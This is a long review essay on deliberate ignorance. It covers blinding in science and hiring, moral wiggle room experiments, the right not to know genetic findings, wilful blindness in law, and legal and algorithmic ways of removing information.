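In blinding, an organization hides information from its own judges because it expects them to misuse it. MacCoun's chapter reviews the practice in data analysis, peer review and hiring.

Blind data analysis is meant to keep scientists from checking unwelcome results for errors more carefully than welcome ones. Software first disguises the data, for instance by adding noise, shifting the values by a secret amount or swapping the labels of the groups. The scientists use the disguised data to decide which observations to exclude and which tests to run, without knowing which choices would favour their hypothesis. Then they remove the disguise and report what they find. In an interview with Stanford News (2015), MacCoun predicted that such work would seem more credible, and he said that the physicist Saul Perlmutter's team found it made them more creative. These are only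 a prediction and a testimonial, and MacCoun himself wanted funders to pay for tests. The method risks little because the scientists get the real data back, whereas a jury that hears a musician from behind a screen may have to decide without ever learning who is playing.

Most American orchestras began to use such screens in the 1970s and 1980s. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) used the change to test for bias against women. Their records came from eight major orchestras and covered 7,065 people and 588 audition rounds from the late 1950s to 1995. They compared how the same person did with and without a screen, because screens might also encourage weaker players to audition, which would distort a simple comparison of women's success rates. In the working-paper version, Goldin and Rouse (1997) report that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain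 preliminary rounds by 50% and her chance of winning the final round severalfold. They also estimate that screens explain between 30% and 55% of the rise in women's share of new hires.

These numbers became far better known than the caveats published with them. Musicians who auditioned only with a screen or only without one provide almost no information about its effect, so the estimates depend on a fraction of the 7,065. According to the abstract of the published article, some estimates have large standard errors and one persistent effect goes in the opposite direction. That effect was in the semifinals, where women did worse behind a screen. Critics took up these problems in 2019, and Reason's *Junk science* treats the findings as significantly overstated. The Jakarta Post's commentary *Can blind auditions help women succeed?* (2019) defends the study because orchestras adopted screens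 on their own, beginning with Boston. They did, which shows that they believed in screens but doesn't establish how much screens helped women. The data suggest a benefit but are too noisy to determine its size.

### Who gains from anonymous review

Experiments on peer review can provide stronger evidence, because an editor can decide at random which referees see authors' names. The Ernst Strüngmann Forum's *Bibliography* for the book lists Rebecca Blank's 1991 trial at the *American Economic Review* among MacCoun's sources. Referees who did not know the author's identity were more critical, and the journal accepted fewer of the papers they judged. Authors from universities just below the top lost most from blind review, while its effect did not differ significantly between women and men.

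MacCoun also cites Amber Budden and colleagues, who found more papers with female first authors after an ecology journal introduced anonymous review. According to *Case for the double-blind peer review* (2018), later critics attributed this small increase to the growing number of women in the field. The journal had not randomly assigned papers to anonymous review, so a general trend was hard to rule out.

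Two newer experiments had each paper judged both with and without its authors' names. In *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations*, Uchida (2025) randomly assigned 245 reviewers to see or not to see the names on conference submissions. Each of the 657 papers went to two reviewers who saw the names and two who did not. Anonymity helped early-career applicants and those from institutions outside the top 20. It made no significant difference by gender, and the papers that blind reviewers favoured were similar in quality to those favoured by the other reviewers.

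The other experiment, led by Tim Pleskac, had more mixed results. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) describes it as a comparison of reviewing with and without authors' names for an academic conference. *Equity and Fairness of Single- versus Double-Blind Review*, a talk abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, reports 530 submissions. Reviewers who saw the names favoured papers with senior coauthors, while those who did not see them were slightly biased against women.

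So anonymity fairly reliably removes an advantage of status but has no consistent effect for women. Removing the status advantage may be enough to justify it. In *No Peeking*, Ballantyne and Celniker defend blind review as the default because it makes science more impartial and credible, though they acknowledge that researchers disagree about when to use it.

### When hiding information backfires

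Blinding a judge helps an applicant if the judge would have held the hidden fact against her, and hurts her if he would have counted it in her favour. In a French trial that MacCoun cites, Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon had the public employment service send firms either ordinary or anonymous résumés. Minority candidates had about a one-in-ten chance of an interview when their names were shown and about a one-in-22 chance when they were hidden. Participation was voluntary, and the firms that took part tended to be well disposed toward minority candidates. When they could see a name, they may have been more forgiving of a gap in employment or a weak qualification.

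An Australian trial with more than 2,000 public servants had a similar result, with assessors slightly more likely to shortlist women when they knew which candidates were women. In the Swedish city of Gothenburg, by contrast, Olof Åslund and Oskar Nordström Skans found that anonymous applications brought women and ethnic minorities more interviews, but only women received more job offers. An employer deciding whether to remove names would therefore have to find out which way its own staff are biased. In a survey of more than 800 human resources professionals, 81% had never worked for an organization that used blinding in hiring.

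Hiding a fact about applicants can also lead selectors to guess it. Many American states and cities have stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, a policy called "ban the box". Suppose that 30% of applicants in one group have a record, compared with 10% in another, and that an employer wants to avoid hiring people with records. With the box, he can turn down those who tick it and treat the rest alike. Without it, he may assume that everyone in the first group has a 30% chance of having a record, which harms the 70% who have none.

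Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr, whom MacCoun also cites, tested this with about 15,000 fictitious applications in New Jersey and New York City, sent before and after such laws took effect. They randomly varied whether the applicant had a typically black or white name and whether he had a conviction. At employers that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than black applicants before the change and 43% more afterwards. This strongly suggests that employers were using race to guess whether applicants had a conviction.

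It may also keep people out of work, but that is less certain. Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen estimated that the laws reduced employment among young black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points. Anne Burton and David Wasser later corrected errors in the dates of the laws. They found a similar drop in the survey that Doleac and Hansen had mainly used, but no clear effect in a much larger one.

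In *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023) weigh these benefits and drawbacks and propose research on algorithms that would hide information that makes human judgments less accurate. The criminal-record studies suggest that this may be difficult, because an algorithm would need to predict what a person will infer from the remaining information.

### Not asking who gets hurt

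In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Kuang, Dana and Weber examined whether generosity in experimental games shows real concern for others. Some participants chose not to find out what a stranger would receive. Unlike an employer who guesses wrongly but may be trying to judge well, they had no excuse.

They used a dictator game, in which one player decides how much both receive. In the basic version, the dictator could take 6 and leave a stranger 1, or take 5 and leave the stranger 5. Dictators knew these payoffs, and 74% chose the equal split. In the version where the stranger's payoff was hidden, 44% of dictators chose not to check it. Among the dictators in that version for whom taking 6 would hurt the stranger, 38% chose the equal split.

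About a third of the participants seem to have wanted to avoid knowingly being unfair, which is different from wanting to be fair. Anyone who cared only about the outcome would have clicked, since it was free, and anyone who cared only about money would have taken 6 in the first version too.

The groups were small, with 19 dictators in the basic version and 32 in the other, but later studies have supported the result. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it with a double-blind procedure, which gave dictators less reason to worry about what the experimenters thought of them. *Ignorance by Choice*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, covered 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average 40% avoided the information, close to the 44% in the original experiment. The option to remain ignorant reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points,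 less than half the 36-point drop that Dana's team had found.

The meta-analysis also found that people who chose to look were about 7 percentage points more generous than people who received the information without asking. This is partly because people who intend to be fair have more use for the information and so are more likely to look. Some of those who stayed ignorant would therefore have been selfish anyway. Their ignorance made no difference to the stranger, although it may have spared them some guilt.

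### Who would rather not know

If the same people avoided all kinds of information, a researcher could predict who would leave a Stasi file closed from how they handle their bank statements. The group report in Chapter 5 cites early work on this by Emily Ho, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein, who published the finished version as *Measuring Information Preferences* in 2021. Their scale has 13 items about health, money, personal qualities and information in general. In one, respondents say whether they would want their doctor to tell them how long they can expect to live.

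In three studies with more than 2,300 participants, the answers were stable over time and predicted whether people would accept or refuse real information. Each person had a general tendency to want or avoid information, but could be keen to know in one domain and reluctant in another. Someone who never checks her investments is therefore somewhat more likely than average to refuse a medical test, but she may still accept one.

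In *Age Differences in Deliberate Ignorance* (2021), Hertwig, Jan Woike and Jürgen Schupp gave 13 scenarios to a representative sample of 1,910 people in Germany. The researchers found that older people were more likely to prefer not to know, and that age was the strongest predictor they examined. They suggest that people may use ignorance more as they age to regulate their emotions, which would fit the theory that people who expect to have less time left care more about feeling well now.

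A simpler possibility is that information is less useful to people with fewer decisions left to make, so a retired person could refuse more of it without being any more afraid of bad news. The survey also compared people of different ages at one time, so it cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of growing up in a different period. A preference for ignorance can also change. At 80, one man in the Stasi study reconsidered his long-standing decision not to read his file after hearing a woman of his generation describe her own experience.

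## When not knowing is justified, and how law prevents or protects it

Deliberate ignorance can be justified, as when an examiner marks scripts without seeing the names. Krueger's group, which took up the forum's questions about norms, concluded that deliberate ignorance is neither categorically good nor categorically bad, either morally or rationally, according to the Ernst Strüngmann Forum's summary of the group's report. The group offers criteria for judging particular cases.

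Whether deliberate ignorance is justified depends partly on whether it harms other people. A football fan who avoids the score affects nobody else, but a man who refuses an HIV test may infect his partner. The risk to others gives them a say in his choice that they would not have if he alone bore the risk.

It also matters whether a person can act on the information. Someone who refuses to hear about a treatable cancer risk gives up more than someone who refuses a Huntington's test. But a Huntington's result can affect plans for children, so it could matter a good deal to a carrier's partner even if the carrier's doctor can't act on it.

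Whether the ignorance is justified then depends on the moral standard. Consequentialists judge a choice by its results, while people who apply a duty-based standard judge it by whether the person did what she owed to others. Some dictators in Dana's experiment would have been selfish even if they had known how their choice affected the stranger. A consequentialist has little reason to object to their ignorance, but they may still have had a duty to the stranger to find out. The positions tend to reverse when a patient refuses a life-saving test result. A consequentialist will want to tell her, while someone who believes in a duty to respect her choice will not.

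### The right not to know

A laboratory that sequences a patient's genome to explain one illness may discover that she is at risk of another. Doctors call this an incidental or secondary finding. In *Is There a Right Not to Know Genetic Information about Oneself?*, Berkman imagines a patient who has ticked a box to decline such findings. Her genome then shows a high risk of a hereditary colon cancer that is treatable if found early and nearly always fatal if found late. Berkman asks whether her doctors should tell her.

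A right not to know would protect her refusal. According to *Fighting a losing battle?*, this right emerged in the 1980s and 1990s and has since gained political and legal recognition. Germany's Genetic Diagnosis Act protects it, and DRZE's *The Right 'not' to know* describes it as part of a person's freedom to decide what she knows about her own health.

In 2013 a working group of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, a professional body, recommended that whenever laboratories sequenced a patient's genome, they also look for certain dangerous variants whose effects doctors could prevent or treat. The list covered 56 genes linked to 24 serious diseases, according to New Scientist's *The Right to Genetic Ignorance* (2013). The working group advised against asking patients whether they wanted these results, because it thought clinicians had a duty to warn them.

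Most bioethicists who responded were very critical, and one group called the advice "paternalistic overreach". In 2014 the College changed its advice to say that patients should be able to opt out before the laboratory analyses their sample. It has kept the opt-out since, and its list has grown to 84 genes in the 2025 version.

Berkman thinks the College should have kept its original position. He defends returning only what he calls high-value information, meaning strong evidence of a serious risk that medicine can reduce. This excludes Huntington's disease, an example he complains that defenders of the right not to know rely on too heavily.

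He first disputes the usual basis for the right, autonomy. Some philosophers argue that a person cannot make an autonomous decision about a risk she has never heard of. The legal scholar Graeme Laurie instead bases the right on psychological privacy, a claim to be left alone with one's own sense of self. In Laurie's view, doctors should presume that a patient may remain ignorant, but a grave disease or an available cure can override that presumption. The decision is harder still when relatives may carry the same variant and need a warning.

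Berkman bases his case on a comparison of two mistakes. If doctors return findings without asking, a few patients will hear news they didn't want. He expects this group to be tiny, because 98% of nearly 5,000 people in one survey wanted to know about preventable, life-threatening conditions. Most of the patients who didn't want the news would probably cope with it better than they expect. If doctors do ask, some patients will refuse by accident and may die as a result. People often sign consent forms without reading or understanding them, and a single 25-year-old who refuses may want to know once she has children.

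He also points out that a doctor who finds a possible tumour on a scan doesn't ask whether the patient wants to know, and he sees no good reason to treat genetic findings differently.

Even so, he would not force the information on anyone. Patients would learn in advance that the laboratory looks for and reports a standard set of risks. Doctors would ask about preferences only where treatment might be useless or unwelcome, for example if the patient is terminally ill or has religious objections to it. Anyone else who objected unprompted would receive counselling, and doctors would respect their refusal if they persisted. The practical difference from the College's present policy is whether someone asks these other patients what they want, which matters because a timid patient may not object without being asked.

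The argument about accidental refusals is the strongest part of the case. The survey is weaker evidence because, as Berkman acknowledges, it asked about hypothetical results. He also mentions, but never properly answers, the objection that telling a patient about a variant could lead her to have an operation she doesn't need. Researchers learned how dangerous many variants are by studying affected families, and the same variant may be less dangerous in someone without that family history. Berkman's tally of harms covers distress and discrimination but not unnecessary treatment.

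In the closing chapter, Engel and Hertwig reply that Berkman's default moves the privilege of ignorance from the patient to the physician, who no longer has to learn what the patient wants. Berkman himself notes the irony and suggests that deliberate ignorance may sometimes be zero-sum. But the possible harms differ, since the patient's ignorance could kill her, while the physician's could expose her to news she would rather not have heard.

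The right to ignorance also faces pressure from outside this debate. *Fighting a losing battle?* describes genetic screening for couples who plan to have children, where people counter this right with a "duty to know". The externality in this case is the effect on a future child.

### Preferences that a planner should ignore

Welfare economists often judge a policy by adding up everyone's well-being, which can include how people feel about what others receive. Bierbrauer argues that they should deliberately ignore some of these social preferences, because counting them can lead to repugnant choices.

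A simple illustration, which is not from his chapter, shows the problem. A planner divides 100 units between A, who gets a, and B, who gets b. B cares only about his own share, so his utility is ln b. A also cares about B, and her utility is ln a + 0.5 ln b. The planner maximizes the sum:

ln a + 1.5 ln b, where a + b = 100

The sum is largest when 1/a = 1.5/b, which gives A 40 units and B 60. A gets less because she cares about B. Even counting her concern for B, she is worse off, with a utility of about 5.74 compared with 5.87 under an equal split. If the planner ignores her concern and maximizes ln a + ln b, each gets 50.

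Spite has the opposite effect. If A resented B's share and had the utility ln a − 0.5 ln b, the same method would give her about 67 units and B 33.

Ignoring such preferences can also leave people worse off. Suppose A loves B so much that her utility is ln a + 2 ln b. Both would then prefer 33 units for A and 67 for B over the planner's 50 each. A can reach that split by giving B 17 units, so the planner's ignorance does no lasting harm as long as gifts are possible. The planner may also know about A's feelings and set them aside, which Kornhauser calls weak disregard.

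### How law discourages ignorance

Zamir and Yair describe three ways law can discourage deliberate ignorance. Two of them are making information conspicuous, as with health warnings on cigarette packets, and imposing a duty to inquire, so that a bank manager has to ask where a client's money comes from. After the book came out, Germany introduced such a duty in its supply chain law, which since 2023 has required large companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers.

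The third way is to treat ignorance as knowledge. Many crimes require that the offender knew what he was doing. *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019) explains that if ignorance always excused people, they would have an incentive to commit crimes while taking care not to know the details. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and American judges direct juries on it with what is known as the ostrich instruction.

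Suppose a stranger pays a man $5,000 to take a locked suitcase through customs and gives him the key. The man thinks it probably contains drugs, and he leaves it locked so that he can say he didn't know. The judge tells the jurors that they may find that he knew if two conditions hold:

1. He believed it was highly probable that the suitcase contained drugs.
2. He deliberately avoided finding out.

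He meets both conditions, so the jury may convict him as if he had looked. He would not meet the first if he had never suspected anything, however foolish he had been, or the second if he had suspected drugs but had no way to check.

The Supreme Court endorsed these conditions in a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*. A company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. Simons (2022) expects the decision to encourage wider use of the doctrine, which American courts have applied to offences as different as money laundering and failure to pay child support.

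Whether wilful blindness deserves the same punishment as knowledge remains controversial. *The Ostrich Instruction* (1990) treats the question as one of how much conviction and evidence amount to knowledge, and Kirfel and Hannikainen (2023), in *Why blame the ostrich?*, still describe the answer as uncertain. Some philosophers think wilful blindness is as bad as knowledge only if the person would have gone ahead after learning the truth. On this view, a courier who would have abandoned the suitcase had he known what was in it is less guilty, but a jury can hardly establish what he would have done. *Blame for Ignorance?*, a 2024 workshop announcement from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, also says there is no clear answer.

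### How law protects ignorance

Law can also keep people from knowing things. In *Institutions Promoting or Countering Deliberate Ignorance*, Teichman, Talley and colleagues distinguish between eliminating information, withholding it and telling people to disregard it. They consider it safest never to create the information.

Constitutional veils of ignorance work at this early stage, because people choose a rule before they know whom it will favour. In the United States, a change in congressional pay cannot take effect until after the next House election, so members vote without knowing whether it will apply to them. Zamir and Yair extend the idea to constitutional rights, since a majority that might one day be a minority has a reason to protect minorities.

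Rules of evidence apply later, once the information exists. If a judge excludes an illegally obtained confession before the trial, the jurors never hear it. If a witness blurts it out, the judge can only tell them to disregard it. Teichman and colleagues report that people often fail to disregard relevant information, although such instructions have worked in some settings.

Expungement seals or erases a criminal record so that employers no longer see an old conviction. J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found that only 6.5% of eligible people in Michigan obtained it within five years of becoming eligible. The state began to clear many records automatically in 2023. Automatic clearance reaches people who would never have applied, but it cannot stop employers from guessing who has a record, as they did when they could no longer ask about convictions.

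The right to be forgotten lets people in the European Union ask a search engine to remove certain outdated or irrelevant results for their name. The original page can stay online, so the information is harder to find but not erased. A 2023 EU directive on consumer credit goes further for cancer survivors by barring insurers who cover a loan from using a cancer diagnosis after a set period, which can be at most 15 years from the end of treatment.

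Governments also keep secrets from the public. Teichman and colleagues suggest that citizens may benefit from not seeing a safety analysis that puts a price on human life. In their other example, the Israeli government might carry out roadworks discreetly on the Sabbath to spare Orthodox Jews distress. It is doubtful that either example counts as deliberate ignorance, because the citizens may never have agreed to it. The case for secrecy is stronger when the government must release its records later, because officials know the public will eventually be able to check what they did.

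### Contracts, firms and algorithms

People can also try to secure ignorance by contract. A model agreement for company takeovers requires a would-be buyer to return or destroy confidential documents within 30 days if the deal fails. This is feasible because the parties know who holds the documents.

A private person has a harder task, because a contract binds only those who sign it. Someone who doesn't want to learn that her father is not her biological parent would need a promise from every doctor and relative who might tell her. She would also have to anticipate how else she could find out, and Teichman and colleagues point out that even a harmless fact like a blood type can reveal it.

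The law may also refuse to enforce such a contract in order to protect others. German fertility clinics must send sperm donors' details to a national registry, which keeps them for 110 years. People who suspect they are donor offspring can request the information, and the donor gets four weeks' notice before they receive it. A donor can therefore no longer be sure of remaining ignorant, although he will hear nothing if nobody asks. Teichman and colleagues go slightly too far when they say that this eliminates the possibility of deliberate ignorance among donors.

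Companies have more control over who knows what. In the group's example, Camile, a manager at an oil company, publicly praises its reserves and finances. Emiliano, who manages an oil field, knows that the reserves are almost gone. Tamika, the finance chief and a board member, knows of a serious weakness in the financial records. Whether the company is liable for fraud depends on which test an American court applies.

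- Under the "bad actor" test, only the speaker's knowledge counts. Camile seems to have known nothing, so the company would probably escape liability.
- Under the "collective scienter" test, the court pools what everyone in the company knows. The company would almost certainly be liable for both statements.
- Under the "puppet-master" test, the knowledge of senior officers and directors counts. Because of Tamika, the company would be liable for the claim about its finances but not for the one about its reserves.

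Under the first and third tests, a company benefits from keeping the right people uninformed. The second test removes that benefit, but it can also punish a company where nobody lied and a message just hadn't arrived.

Subsidiaries can separate knowledge further. BP had 246 of them on five levels at the time of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. Tax rules and national regulation explain much of such complexity, so a complicated structure doesn't prove that anyone wanted to remain ignorant. Some separation is useful, for example between an accounting firm's auditors and the consultants who advise the same client.

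An algorithm can ignore a fact more reliably than a juror can, but removing race from its data achieves little if postcodes reveal much the same thing. Removing postcodes as well can make predictions less accurate, since they may also carry legitimate information about, say, whether a borrower will repay.

Teichman and colleagues illustrate the conflict between accuracy and equality with a population in which 90% of people belong to one race and 10% to another. One algorithm is right about everyone in the larger group and wrong about everyone in the smaller one, so its overall accuracy is 90%. Another is right 85% of the time for both groups. Training only for overall accuracy would favor the first algorithm, and using the second instead would lower overall accuracy by five percentage points.

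Developers can correct such disparities by changing the training data, adding a fairness requirement during learning or adjusting the results afterwards. Each method requires information about race at some stage, even if the final decision is supposed to be made without it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets developers of high-risk systems use such sensitive data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias.

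The public may not regard the three methods as equally fair. Ilana Ritov and Eyal Zamir found that people were less willing to accept a selection procedure if an identifiable person had tentatively won a place and then lost it. People might therefore find changes to the training data more acceptable than changes to the results, although the study was not about algorithms.
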